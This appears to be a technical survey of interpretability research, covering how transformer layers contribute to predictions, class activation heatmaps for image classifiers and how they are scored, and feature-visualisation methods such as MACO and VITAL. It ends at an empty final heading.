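Sun, Song and colleagues (2025), in *The Curse of Depth in Large Language Models*, removed one layer at a time from pre-norm Qwen3, LLaMA2 and DeepSeek models and tested them on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects. Removing any one of many later layers, especially after the 18th, had little effect on the score. In BERT-Large, a post-norm model, the deep layers mattered more than the early ones. The researchers also trained two 130-million-parameter models that differed only in the position of the normalisation, and found the same contrast. This is much stronger evidence that the pattern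 is linked to pre-norm than a survey of existing models could provide.

Their explanation follows from the growth of the residual stream. The Jacobian of a pre-norm block is

$$\frac{\partial y}{\partial x} = I + \frac{\partial f}{\partial\,\mathrm{LN}(x)}\,\frac{\partial\,\mathrm{LN}(x)}{\partial x}$$

where $I$ is the bypass and LN is the normalisation. The last factor shrinks as the stream grows, so in late layers most of the gradient goes around the block. Heatmaps of these Jacobians in LLaMA2-7B show a bright diagonal, which is the bypass, while everything else fades with depth.

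Sun, Song and colleagues proposed multiplying the normalised input of layer $\ell$ by $1/\sqrt{\ell}$. This lowered perplexity from 17.02 to 15.71 in a model with a billion parameters. In smaller models, removing a deep layer did more damage with the scaling than without it. Better use of depth may not explain all of the gain, because in the 130-million-parameter model, starting the weights at a smaller scale was enough to lower perplexity from 26.73 to 26.04, while the new method reached 25.76.

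Protein models have a similar pattern. *From Words to Amino Acids* reports that skipping a large share of the second half of the 15-billion-parameter ESM2 had little effect on later layers, though the pattern was less clear in ESM3.

### What the later layers do

In *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) studied how the 80 layers of Llama 3.1 70B affect one another, using ten problems from GSM8K, a set of school maths questions. Relative to the size of the residual stream, the layers' contributions were fairly steady in the first half of the network, dropped sharply near the middle and rose again only in the last few layers.

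They then skipped one layer at a time and measured how much the contributions of later layers changed. Skipping a layer in the second half of the network changed those contributions little, but it affected the prediction at the current token about as much as skipping an earlier layer. In a second version, they skipped the layer only up to a certain point in the text and measured the effect on the tokens after it. Skipping layers in the second half had almost no effect on those tokens. The later layers seem to adjust the prediction of the next word rather than compute intermediate results for other layers to use.

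Harder problems did not shift the work to deeper layers, whether Csordás and colleagues graded them by difficulty or by the number of facts to combine. They also trained linear maps from every layer of a 28-layer Qwen model to every layer of a 48-layer one. The most accurate maps joined layers at the same relative depth, which suggests that the deeper model spreads similar work over more layers. (A map of this kind shows which layers match best, but the deeper model may still do some things that the shallower one doesn't.)

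Small models trained from scratch on maths were an exception, using more layers for later steps of a calculation. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* finds another exception, that the depth needed depends on the word. Early layers are enough for function words such as "the", while recalling facts takes later ones.

Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues (2026) revived the ensemble idea for language models in *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar*. In the Pythia models, middle layers turned the residual stream by an average angle roughly proportional to 1/depth. They also fitted a formula to about 200 training runs of another model family, in which the part of the loss due to limited depth fell as depth to the power −1.2 ± 0.3. Averaging would give a power of −1, because the mean squared error of an average of $n$ independent estimates is proportional to $1/n$.

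The power alone doesn't rule out layers that follow a smooth curve in small steps, since such layers could also produce it in their small test networks if training stopped early. But they also found that successive layers in Pythia pushed the residual stream in largely unrelated directions, which doesn't fit a smooth curve.

### Effective depth depends on the definition

Many of these studies give a model an "effective depth", meaning the number of layers that do substantial work. Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025), in *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*, calculated it in three ways for Qwen2.5 models of 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. These are the results for the 64-layer Qwen2.5-32B on GSM8K:

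| Effective depth is the layer where … | Layer | Share of depth |
|---|---|---|
| layers switch from erasing what is in the stream to strengthening it | 46 | 73% |
| the gap between the prediction so far and the final one has halved | 57 | 91% |
| the top five words so far start to overlap clearly with the final five | 59 | 94% |

Over a quarter of the layers look dispensable by the first definition, but hardly any do by the last. Hu and colleagues found that the share changed little with model size, task difficulty or training for long chains of reasoning, but they describe their measures as somewhat unstable.

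Gahtan, Galil and Bronstein (2026), in *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth*, show how misleading such a number can be. Their score equals the number of layers $L$ if the stream is completely different after each layer, and 1 if it never changes. But the stream is a running total, and the totals after 31 and 32 layers have 31 additions in common. Even if every layer added something entirely new, the score would be only

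$$\frac{2L}{L+1}$$

which is 1.94 for 32 layers and never reaches 2. Fifteen of their sixteen models scored below this value, mainly because different layers made correlated additions. Random weights gave scores of the same order. For the 64-layer Qwen3.5-27B, the score divided by the number of layers was 0.021 after training and 0.022 with random weights. A low score is therefore no evidence that layers are idle.

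Correlated additions can be consistent with the unrelated directions that Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues found, because the similarity measure of Gahtan and colleagues ignores rotations. Two layers' additions can point in different directions and still count as similar if they vary in the same way from one text to another.

### Tests in which late layers matter

Bypassing a layer can do considerable damage that a multiple-choice score doesn't show. *Persistent Depth Ordering amid Shifting Block-Bypass Responses in Language Model Pretraining* (Tao, Cheng and Xie, 2026) bypassed one layer at a time and counted how often the model's top choice for the next token changed. On general text, it changed an average of 13% of the time for the 7-billion-parameter OLMo-2 and 27% for the 1-billion-parameter version.

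They also found that the effect of bypassing a layer depends on both how much that layer would have written and how strongly the remaining layers react to the gap. In a small Pythia model, the effect grew during training because the layers wrote more relative to the size of the residual stream, even though the reaction to a gap of fixed relative size weakened slightly.

Song, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning*, tested how the scoring method affects which layers seem to matter. When they scored MMLU by the probability the model gave each answer, only the earliest layers seemed important. When the model had to write out its answer, removing middle and deep layers also hurt performance considerably. On GSM8K, removing certain single layers of Qwen3-8B, such as 6, 23 or 35, lowered accuracy by more than 50 percentage points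 in the worst cases.

Retraining doesn't fully repair this kind of damage. In *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning*, Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) removed a quarter of the layers from Llama 3.1 8B and retrained it on answers from the intact model. The pruned model recovered nearly 90% of its original performance on multiple-choice tests, but only 63% on tasks that required it to write. When they retrained pruned models specifically on GSM8K, Llama reached 51.5%, compared with 79.3% for the intact model.

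Accumulating errors probably explain part of the difference. If a damaged model gets each token right 99% of the time and one mistake ruins the answer, it will complete a 200-token solution only 13% of the time. But Shrestha and colleagues also tested just the first token of the answer to sums such as (7 + 5) − 6, and removing layers near the middle of Llama caused large drops on that test too, so those layers apparently do some of the arithmetic.

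### Reading a plot with layers in order

In a residual network, the input to layer 40 is the sum of the original input and everything the earlier layers have added to it, so layer 40 may depend much more on layer 12 than on layer 39. A plot with layers along its axis makes it look as if layer 40 works only on what layer 39 produced.

In *Transformer Layers as Painters*, Sun, Pickett and colleagues (2024) tested how much layer order matters by rearranging the middle layers of Llama 2 and BERT without retraining. Performance fell gradually when these layers ran in reverse, in random order or all at once from the same input. Reversing or shuffling them worked better than skipping them, and replacing them with copies of the central layer hurt performance most. The middle layers therefore seem to use the same format for their inputs and outputs but compute different things, which is hard to reconcile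 with a simple ensemble of similar layers.

Some rearrangements of layers do little or no harm. *Programs-of-Layers in LLMs through the Lens of Cortical Areas* reports that running layers 18 to 22 of Qwen3-8B twice improved its accuracy on part of a multiple-choice test, though this is only one model and one test. *No Free Swap* finds that swapping layers 4 and 5 of GPT-2 Medium barely changed its predictions, while any swap involving the first or last layer changed them greatly.

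Layer order matters more for some tasks and models than for others. Sun, Pickett and colleagues found that rearranging layers hurt performance most on maths and reasoning tasks, and that running layers in parallel failed badly only on maths. *When Does Depth Help?* found that shuffling the layers of models that make predictions from tabular data cut their average accuracy from 0.806 to 0.650 across 60 datasets.

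The horizontal axis of such a plot therefore shows the order in which the layers run, but not which layers depend on which. Similarly, a large gradient at layer 10 means that a change there would affect the output, but most of that effect may bypass the layers in between.

Csordás and colleagues use a more detailed display, a heatmap with a cell for each pair of layers. To fill a cell, they subtract one layer's contribution from the input of a later layer and measure how much the later layer's contribution changes. They don't pass the change on through the layers in between, so the cell shows only the direct effect. In Llama 3.1 70B, the heatmap for effects on later tokens has a few isolated bright cells, some for layers that are far apart. Each cell records the largest effect found in a small set of maths problems, so a bright cell shows that one layer can strongly affect another, but not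 how often it does.

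## Heatmaps of image regions and their lost spatial detail

Pixel-level saliency maps are noisy partly because the gradient passes back through every layer. A class activation map avoids most of this backward pass by stopping at a late layer and showing which regions of the image supported a class. It loses spatial detail because the last layers of many image classifiers divide the image into only a few dozen cells.

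### From a class score to a heatmap

Bolei Zhou and colleagues introduced class activation mapping, or CAM, in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization* (2015). It needs a network with a particular ending. After the last convolutional layer, global average pooling reduces each feature map to its average, and one linear layer turns these averages into class scores. If $A^k_{ij}$ is the activation of channel $k$ at row $i$ and column $j$, $Z$ is the number of cells and $w^c_k$ is the weight between channel $k$ and class $c$, the score (without its bias) is

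$$S^c = \sum_k w^c_k\,\frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j} A^k_{ij} = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\Big(\sum_k w^c_k A^k_{ij}\Big)$$

The sum in brackets is the map. Its average over all cells equals the class score, so each cell's value shows how much that cell added to the score.

VGG ends in several fully connected layers, and retraining the network would require replacing them first. *Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) reports that this change raised VGG's ImageNet error from 30.38% to 33.40%.

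Grad-CAM works on the original network because it takes the channel weights from the gradient. It passes the gradient of the class score $y^c$ back to a chosen convolutional layer, usually the last, and averages it over all the cells of each channel. It then multiplies each channel's feature map by that average, adds up the results and replaces negative values with zero:

$$\alpha^c_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}, \qquad L^c = \mathrm{relu}\Big(\sum_k \alpha^c_k A^k\Big)$$

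Finally, it enlarges $L^c$ to the size of the photograph.

Suppose a layer has two channels on a 2 × 2 grid. One has an activation of 4 in the top left cell and an average gradient of 0.5 for "cat". The other has an activation of 6 in the bottom right cell and an average gradient of −0.25. The weighted sum is 2 in the top left and −1.5 in the bottom right. Grad-CAM's last step sets negative values to zero, so only the top left cell is highlighted. Selvaraju and colleagues found that without this step, the maps sometimes highlighted other objects too. In a network with the final layers that CAM requires, the gradient is $w^c_k/Z$ in every cell, and Grad-CAM gives the same map as CAM except for its scale and the missing negative values.

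A coarse map is enough for some purposes. Selvaraju and colleagues trained VGG to tell doctors from nurses, using pictures from an image search, but its accuracy was only 82% on a more balanced test set. Grad-CAM showed that the network relied on faces and hairstyles. In the training pictures, 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. After the researchers added pictures of male nurses and female doctors to the training set, accuracy rose to 90%.

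They also compared several kinds of map with the effect of covering patches of the photograph. The rank correlation was low for both Grad-CAM (0.254) and guided backpropagation (0.168), and the comparison may favour Grad-CAM because covering patches also produces a coarse map.

Guided Grad-CAM adds detail by multiplying the Grad-CAM map by a guided backpropagation map. The result is sharp and specific to one class, but all its fine detail comes from guided backpropagation, which failed Adebayo and colleagues' randomisation test.

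### How much detail each layer keeps

A standard residual network halves the grid five times. For a photograph of 224 × 224 pixels, its four stages end with these grids:

| Stage | Grid | Number of cells | Pixels per cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56 × 56 | 3,136 | 4 × 4 |
| 2 | 28 × 28 | 784 | 8 × 8 |
| 3 | 14 × 14 | 196 | 16 × 16 |
| 4 | 7 × 7 | 49 | 32 × 32 |

The final map has one value for every 1,024 pixels in the photograph. *CAMERAS* (Jalwana, Akhtar and colleagues, 2021) points out that interpolation therefore supplies 99.9% of the values in the enlarged heatmap.

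Adding layers does not by itself make the grid coarser. Residual networks with 18 and 152 layers both end with a 7 × 7 grid, because the extra layers go between the steps that halve the grid's height and width. Selvaraju and colleagues made maps from successive layers of a 200-layer network and found that most neighbouring layers gave similar maps, with larger changes where the grid shrank.

However, extra layers widen the area of the photograph that each cell depends on. In a 50-layer residual network, a cell in the last map can depend on pixels anywhere in the photograph. CAM still treats the cell as if it described the 32 × 32 pixels at the same position. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) calls this assumption "a huge leap of trust", but adds that convolutional networks do preserve local information.

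A map made from an earlier layer keeps more spatial detail, but early channels detect simple patterns that occur in many objects. A channel for vertical edges may respond to both a dog and the fence behind it, and Grad-CAM gives the whole channel a single weight, so it can't weight the dog's edges in that channel more than the fence's.

Dong, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Class Activation Maps for Segmentation*, turned Grad-CAM maps from each of VGG's five stages into object outlines and scored their overlap with hand-drawn ones, with 100 as a perfect match. The score was 10.13 for the first stage, 14.03 for the fourth and 25.31 for the last. Adding the five maps together gave 21.57, worse than the last one alone. *Bagging Regional Classification Activation Maps for Weakly Supervised Object Localization* (2022) reports a similar gap between layers in a residual network. Even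 with a method designed for intermediate layers, localisation was 30.97% worse at the 56 × 56 layer than at the last.

### Four ways to recover the detail

LayerCAM, which Peng-Tao Jiang and colleagues introduced in 2021, gives every location its own weight. It doesn't average the gradient over the channel, but multiplies each activation by the gradient at the same cell, counting negative gradients as zero:

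$$L^c_{ij} = \mathrm{relu}\Big(\sum_k \mathrm{relu}\Big(\frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}\Big)A^k_{ij}\Big)$$

If the edge channel has an activation of 4 on both the dog and the fence, and the gradient for "dog" is 1 on the dog and −1 on the fence, the average gradient is zero and Grad-CAM ignores the channel. LayerCAM uses the gradient at each location instead, and gives the dog a value of 4 and the fence 0. In tests by Dong and colleagues, LayerCAM scored 26.14 with the last layer alone and 30.83 with maps from all five stages. LayerCAM's drawback is that individual gradients are noisier than their average.

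*POLY-CAM* (Englebert, Cornu and De Vleeschouwer, 2022) weights channels without using gradients. It enlarges each channel's feature map and uses it as a mask on the photograph. The channel's weight depends on how much the class probability rises when only the part the map highlights is visible, how much it falls when that part is hidden, or both. This takes at least one forward pass per channel, and a layer can have 2,048 channels.

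Poly-CAM then works backwards from the last layer. At each step, it enlarges the current map, divides each value in an earlier layer's map by the average of its local block, and multiplies the two maps together. Suppose a coarse cell is 0.8 and the four finer cells inside it are 3, 1, 0 and 0. Their average is 1, so the new values are 2.4, 0.8, 0 and 0, which still average 0.8 (ignoring some smoothing between blocks). The later layer therefore sets a region's relevance, while the earlier layer only distributes it within the region. Without the division, the maps shrank to a few high-contrast spots such as eyes and beaks.

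CAMERAS uses only the last layer but enlarges the photograph. The same filters produce a bigger feature map from a bigger image, so a photograph of 1,000 × 1,000 pixels gives a final grid of about 32 × 32. Jalwana and colleagues run the network at seven sizes and discard any size at which the predicted class changes. They scale the activations and gradients back to the original size, average each over the remaining copies and multiply the two averages cell by cell. As with SmoothGrad, the result describes the network's behaviour on altered copies, and an enlarged dog may activate different filters than the original does.

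RefineCAM, the simplest of the four, combines maps made with any existing CAM method from a shallow layer and several deeper ones (Domeniconi, Stramiglio and colleagues, 2026, *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM*). It enlarges the maps to the size of the photograph and multiplies them pixel by pixel, so a pixel stays bright only if it is bright in every map. This removes much of the noise from the shallow map, but it can't restore a region that any of the layers missed.

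### Insertion, deletion and localisation scores

In 2018, Vitali Petsiuk and colleagues introduced insertion and deletion scores, which test a map against the network's own output. Deletion works like the patch test of Goh and colleagues, except that a program replaces single pixels with blurred ones and plots the probability of the class. A smaller area under the curve is again better. For insertion, the program starts with a blurred photograph and restores the pixels in the same order, so a larger area is better.

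Englebert and colleagues calculated both scores for 2,000 ImageNet photographs. RISE, the last method in the table, applies thousands of smooth random masks to the photograph, one at a time, and averages the masks, weighting each by the class probability the network outputs for the masked photograph.

| | VGG: insertion | VGG: deletion | ResNet-50: insertion | ResNet-50: deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
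| Integrated Gradients | 0.41 | 0.10 | 0.52 | 0.16 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.54 | 0.20 | 0.62 | 0.29 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.58 | 0.18 | 0.65 | 0.31 |
| LayerCAM | 0.58 | 0.14 | 0.65 | 0.30 |
| Poly-CAM | 0.61 | 0.15 | 0.67 | 0.28 |
| RISE | 0.62 | 0.18 | 0.67 | 0.28 |

Integrated Gradients has the best deletion scores in the table and the worst insertion scores. As in Samek and colleagues' test, removing the pixels it ranks highest quickly ruins the prediction. But those pixels are not enough for the network to recognise the object, so a deletion score on its own can be misleading.

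Both tests also use partly blurred photographs unlike anything in the training data. For this reason, Englebert and colleagues call visual inspection the "golden standard". That seems a poor alternative, since Adebayo and colleagues showed how convincing a map from a random network can look. (Poly-CAM did pass their randomisation test.)

Localisation scores compare the map with a hand-drawn box or outline around the object. In the pointing game, a map scores a hit if its brightest point lies on the object. For ResNet-50, CAMERAS raised the hit rate from Grad-CAM's 90.4% to 94.2% on the PASCAL VOC photographs, and from 57.3% to 69.9% on the more cluttered COCO photographs. For VGG, the two methods scored about the same on both sets. Always choosing the centre of the photograph gets 69.6% on PASCAL VOC, which makes the high scores there less impressive. The pointing game also uses only one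 point of each map, so it can't show whether the rest of the detail is right.

A more basic problem with localisation scores is that the network may not rely on the object being localised. Englebert and colleagues trained a network to detect abnormal bone X-rays, and heatmaps suggested that the network relied mostly on plaster casts. A map that highlights the cast would score badly for localisation even though it correctly showed what the prediction was based on.

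### Comparing a class with its nearest rival

*Finer-CAM* (Zhang, Gu and colleagues, 2025) keeps the heatmap's grid but changes what the map explains. The researchers argue that maps of similar classes look alike because an ordinary map includes everything that supports a class, even if it supports a similar class equally well. In their example, Grad-CAM highlights the bodies of two blue birds, the blue grosbeak and the grandala, although the main visible difference is in the wings.

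Finer-CAM takes the gradient of the difference between the two scores, $y^c - \gamma y^d$, where $d$ is the rival class and $\gamma$ sets the strength of the comparison. The channel weights become

$$\alpha^{c,d}_k = \alpha^c_k - \gamma\,\alpha^d_k$$

Suppose the channel for a blue body has a weight of 0.9 for the grosbeak and 0.8 for the grandala, while the channel for wing colour has weights of 0.5 and 0.1. With $\gamma = 0.6$, the usual setting, the new weights are 0.42 for the body and 0.44 for the wings. The wings now count slightly more than the body, but the map still has the same number of cells. In practice, Zhang and colleagues average the weighted maps over the three most similar classes.

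On a set of 525 bird species, Finer-CAM barely changed Grad-CAM's deletion score, from 0.079 to 0.076. Zhang and colleagues consider the score unsuitable because it ignores the rival class. They instead hid the 5% of pixels that were brightest in the heatmap and measured how much more the probability of the correct class fell than that of its rival. This difference rose from 0.174 to 0.192, but some improvement was likely because Finer-CAM works on almost the same quantity.

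Its localisation results are more independent. The share of the map's total brightness inside the box around the object rose from 0.582 to 0.629 on another set of bird photographs, but only from 0.561 to 0.565 on photographs of cars.

### Trivial maps with good scores

Domeniconi and colleagues tested some common scores with maps that contain no information. One map was 0.5 everywhere except for one pixel set to 0 and another set to 1. It did about as well as real CAM maps on Average Drop, a widely used measure of how much confidence is lost when the photograph is multiplied by the map. A map of all ones would get a perfect score, because it leaves the photograph unchanged. The uninformative map also did well on ADCC, which combines Average Drop with two other measures to prevent such failures.

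To find better heatmap scores, one study used images in which it was fairly certain what the network relied on. These images showed small circles, squares and triangles on crowded backgrounds from the *Where's Waldo?* books, with the same mix of backgrounds for every shape. The networks identified about 99% of the shapes correctly. Of the scores compared, Average Drop agreed least with the shapes' true positions, and the study's own score, ARCC, agreed best. ARCC combines a removal test, how little of the image the map highlights, and how stable the map is when the network sees only the highlighted part. The true positions only approximate what the network used, since it might recognise a triangle from one corner.

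RefineCAM raised the ARCC of four out of five CAM methods on an 18-layer residual network. LayerCAM's rose from 0.52 to 0.55. However, RefineCAM was compared with unrefined maps from the same shallow layer, so these results don't show that it is better than the usual map from the last layer.

Some of the gain also comes from the way ARCC works. Domeniconi and colleagues tried replacing the product of the maps with its $n$th root, where $n$ is the number of maps. The root keeps the pixels in the same order, so the removal test, which depends only on that order, should give the same result. But LayerCAM's average ARCC was 0.74 with the plain product and 0.70 with the root. The difference must come from the other two parts of the score, and probably reflects the smaller area that the plain product highlights.

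Comparing results across papers is even harder. In *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision*, Eshghi, Saadatfar and colleagues (2026) reviewed 57 papers on CAM methods and found that many used different layers, input sizes, thresholds and replacement pixels. They recommend that every paper state these choices and the number of forward and backward passes.

### Is a sharper map more faithful?

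The best evidence that the lost spatial detail can be recovered comes from Poly-CAM. Englebert and colleagues subtracted the deletion score from the insertion score as they added earlier layers to the last one. The difference rose from 0.42 with the last layer alone to 0.46 with all five on VGG, and from 0.33 to 0.39 on ResNet-50. With only the earliest layer, it was 0.26 on VGG and 0.22 on ResNet-50, so the improvement depends on combining early layers with late ones.

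But very fine detail may not be necessary. On ResNet-50, a map from the 14 × 14 layer alone also reached 0.39, though on VGG the corresponding layer did worse than the last layer. RISE, whose maps are smooth, matched Poly-CAM on ResNet-50 and came close on VGG, with 0.44. These maps differ much more in appearance than in score.

A crisp outline in a Poly-CAM or RefineCAM map may also show where the object ends without showing that the network used that outline. The early activations that sharpen the map follow the edges in the photograph and are the same whichever class the user asks about; only their weights change. A more direct test would take one 32 × 32 block and compare the effect of hiding its brightest pixels with the effect of hiding the same number of its darkest.

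On present evidence, the higher-resolution methods are modestly more faithful than Grad-CAM in some networks, but the improvement is much smaller than their appearance suggests. Eshghi and colleagues also warn that a high-resolution map isn't automatically better, and they describe changing the question, as Finer-CAM does, as a way to make the extra detail more meaningful.

### Vision transformers

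A vision transformer cuts the photograph into patches, often of 16 × 16 pixels, and represents each patch as a token. The original design keeps all the tokens through every layer, so with patches of that size, a 224 × 224 photograph always has a 14 × 14 grid of tokens. Grad-CAM can treat this grid as a feature map, with the tokens as cells and the entries of their vectors as channels.

In a standard vision transformer, the grid does not shrink with depth as it does in a convolutional network, but it is less certain what each cell represents. Attention can combine information from distant patches in the very first layer, so a late token may hold little information about its own patch. Many of these models also make their prediction from a separate class token. The patch tokens from the last layer then have no effect on the score, so their gradient is zero and Grad-CAM has to use an earlier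 point in the network.

Other methods use the transformer's own structure. Eshghi and colleagues describe TS-CAM, which combines class information in the patch tokens with attention maps, and MCTformer, which gives each class its own token and uses that token's attention to the patches as a heatmap. Eshghi and colleagues caution that attention shows how tokens exchange information, not how much each token matters for the prediction. Relevance propagation, which has rules for transformers, is an alternative.

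Some vision transformers merge patches in deeper layers, which makes their final grid coarse. On one of these, Swin-Tiny, RefineCAM lowered the ARCC of four out of five methods, including LayerCAM's from 0.30 to 0.27. This may be because attention moves information between positions, so multiplying early and late maps removes evidence that has moved.

Newer methods sometimes get their sharp outlines from a separate model, such as Meta's image-segmentation model SAM. Eshghi and colleagues point out that the resulting map partly reflects what SAM has learned about objects, so a precise outline may reveal nothing about the classifier.

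## Synthesised images of what a unit responds to

A heatmap shows where in a photograph the evidence for a class lies, but not what the network detected there. One way to find out is activation maximisation, which searches for an image that activates a chosen unit as strongly as possible. The method goes back to a 2009 paper by Dumitru Erhan and colleagues. It uses the same kind of gradient as a saliency map, but it usually starts from noise instead of a photograph and follows the gradient for hundreds of steps.

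### Why the search produces noise

At each step, a program runs the current image $x$ through the trained network, computes the gradient of the unit's activation $a$ with respect to every pixel, and moves the pixels a little in the direction that raises $a$:

$$x \leftarrow r\left(x + \eta\,\frac{\partial a}{\partial x}\right)$$

The weights stay fixed, $\eta$ is the step size, and $r$ is a small correction to the image. Without this correction, the search usually produces noise that still activates the unit strongly.

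This happens partly because small changes to many pixels add up, even if they don't form an object. A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers. If each has a gradient of 0.001 and moves by 0.01, the activation rises by about 1.5, although hardly anyone would notice the change in a single pixel. In *Feature Visualization*, Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017) also attribute the problem to pooling and strided convolutions, which leave checkerboard patterns in the gradient, but they did not consider this a full explanation. Muzellec and colleagues later measured a similar effect in saliency maps. In image synthesis, the effect accumulates over many steps.

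### Blurring, and a live view of every unit

In *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization* (2015), Yosinski, Clune and colleagues combined four corrections. They shrank all pixel values slightly so that a few extreme ones could not dominate, and blurred the image every few steps. They also set pixels to zero if they had small values or contributed little to the activation. Together, these corrections produced recognisable, if ghostly, objects from a network almost identical to AlexNet.

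They also released a program that shows every unit's activations live while the user moves things in front of a webcam. The fifth layer, for example, appears as 256 small grey squares, one for each channel. Selecting a channel brings up its synthetic images and the nine training photographs that activate it most.

One channel in that layer responded to the faces of people, cats and lions, although ImageNet has no class for faces. Another responded most strongly to dog faces but also to flowers on a blanket. The nine photographs that activated it most contained no flowers, so anyone who looked only at those would have missed its response to them. In the last three layers, camera noise alone changed activations noticeably.

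### Jitter and the Fourier parametrisation

Blurring removes edges along with the noise. Olah and colleagues used two other techniques on GoogLeNet, a 2014 image classifier also known as InceptionV1.

One method is to move the image during the search. Before each of 2,560 steps, one program padded the image, shifted it by up to 16 pixels, rescaled it by up to 5%, rotated it by up to 5 degrees and shifted it again by up to 8 pixels. Fine patterns that depend on exact alignment with the network's grid stop activating the unit when they move by a pixel or two, but an eye or a patch of fur still activates it.

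The other technique changes what the search adjusts. Any image is a sum of waves, from broad ones that carry large areas of light and dark to fine ones that carry edges and texture. In the Fourier parametrisation, the program adjusts the waves rather than the pixels:

$$x = \mathcal{F}^{-1}(z \odot w)$$

Here $z$ holds an adjustable number for each wave, $w$ multiplies it by a fixed factor that is larger for broader waves, and $\mathcal{F}^{-1}$ adds the waves into an image. In plain gradient ascent, the factor acts twice, once when the gradient passes back to $z$ and again when $z$ changes the image. For the same gradient, a broad wave with a factor of 1 therefore changes 100 times as much per step as a fine wave with a factor of 0.1. Fine detail can still appear, but only if the gradient keeps pointing towards it over many steps.

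The resulting pictures were far clearer, with textures in the middle layers and parts of objects in later ones. A single picture can still mislead. One unit's image showed a pair of eyes under downward curves, so the unit seemed to detect the top of a dog's head. Olah and colleagues then generated several images at once, penalising similarity between them. Some had no eyes and one had upward curves, which suggested that the unit mostly responded to fur. Photographs from the dataset supported this, including one of a spoon with a colour and texture similar to fur.

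### Where the method failed, and MACO

Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023) report in *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization* that about a dozen random transformations were enough for networks like VGG, but that no number was enough for ResNet50V2 (a revised 50-layer residual network) or vision transformers. They used a vision transformer to make ten images for each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes, then averaged the strength of each spatial frequency across the images. The high frequencies were much stronger than in real photographs, which did not happen with VGG.

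They suspect that the factor $w$ stops working when a network is too deep. But vision transformers differ from VGG in much more than depth, so this comparison can't show that depth is the cause.

Their remedy, MACO, depends on the fact that each wave has both a magnitude, which is its strength, and a phase, which sets where its peaks fall. The waves $\sin x$, $\tfrac{1}{3}\sin 3x$ and $\tfrac{1}{5}\sin 5x$ add up to a row of nearly flat steps with steep edges. If we shift the waves relative to one another, the edges disappear, though every magnitude is the same as before. People recognise objects mainly by phase, so MACO fixes the magnitudes and searches only over the phases:

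1. Compute the average magnitude $r$ of each wave over a large set of photographs. This is necessary only once.
2. Choose starting phases $\varphi$.
3. Build the image $x = \mathcal{F}^{-1}(r e^{i\varphi})$.
4. Add slight noise, cut out a random part of the image (a quarter of it on average) and enlarge it.
5. Compute the gradient of the unit's activation with respect to the phases, and change them to raise the activation.
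6. Repeat steps 3 to 5, 256 times in all.

The image therefore can't fill up with fine waves, even if following the gradient would add them. Fel and colleagues also average the pixel gradients from all the steps, as SmoothGrad does, and use the average to make the unimportant parts of the image transparent.

They scored 500 class images from each network. The first two measures in the table are distances from real photographs, so lower is better. The last is the share of images that a separate VGG network assigned to the intended class.

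| | FlexiViT | ViT | ResNet50V2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from photographs of the class: Fourier | 1,815 | 1,817 | 1,837 |
| Distance from photographs of the class: MACO | 1,473 | 1,097 | 1,248 |
| FID, a distance between whole sets of images: Fourier | 250 | 258 | 318 |
| FID: MACO | 231 | 242 | 313 |
| Recognised by VGG: Fourier | 30% | 30% | 20% |
| Recognised by VGG: MACO | 64% | 50% | 90% |

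An experiment with 174 people tested whether the images helped them predict what activates a unit. Participants saw two copies of a photograph, each with a different part covered, and had to pick the one that would activate an output unit more. Those who had seen MACO images of the unit did better than those who had seen Fourier images. The Fourier group did not do significantly better than people who had seen no synthetic images. Overall, vision transformers were harder to predict than VGG or ResNet-50.

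This is better evidence than the distances, which improve as images become more realistic. Fel and colleagues acknowledge that a realistic image is not necessarily a good explanation, and that showing a spurious feature may require an image unlike any photograph. The fixed magnitudes could hide such a feature. Realism also trades off against activation. When they removed the transparency, cropping and noise from MACO on FlexiViT, the class score rose from 5.1 to 11.7, but the images became less natural.

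### Matching real activations instead of maximising one

*Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (Zhu and Cangelosi, 2025) still maximises activations in the middle layers of convolutional networks and vision transformers, and uses the same procedure to make adversarial examples. *VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) instead searches for an image whose activations in several layers have the same distribution as those of reference photographs, such as pictures of the class.

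Suppose a channel has activations of 0, 5, 5 and 5 at four positions in the synthetic image, and real photographs typically give 0, 0, 1 and 6. VITAL sorts both lists, pairs their values in order and penalises the differences. The search then lowers two of the 5s and raises the third. This discourages the repeated patterns that fill many Fourier and MACO images, even though repetition would increase the channel's total activation.

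The table shows how often the network under study classified the images correctly, followed by the same figure for CLIP, a separate model trained on images and captions.

| | ResNet-50: same network | ResNet-50: CLIP | ViT-L-16: same network | ViT-L-16: CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fourier | 21.3% | 6.7% | 25.3% | 1.7% |
| MACO | 29.4% | 12.9% | 44.3% | 3.9% |
| VITAL | 99.9% | 66.6% | 99.8% | 68.2% |
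| Real photographs | – | 69.1% | – | 64.8% |

The older methods synthesise an image to raise the score of one class, but the same network usually assigns the finished image to another. Görgün and colleagues attribute this to irrelevant features that appear in the images. In their study, 58 people also described VITAL's images more accurately than those of the other methods.

VITAL gets some of this clarity from the reference photographs. If most pictures of a bird include grass, matching their activations will tend to add grass to the synthetic image, whether or not the unit uses it. For units in the middle of the network, VITAL therefore weights each activation by its relevance to the unit, calculated with LRP. The main results for class units omit this step, so those images may partly show what photographs of the class usually contain. CLIP recognised the synthetic images for ViT-L-16 more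 often than real photographs, which seems to support this.

### Can the images be trusted?

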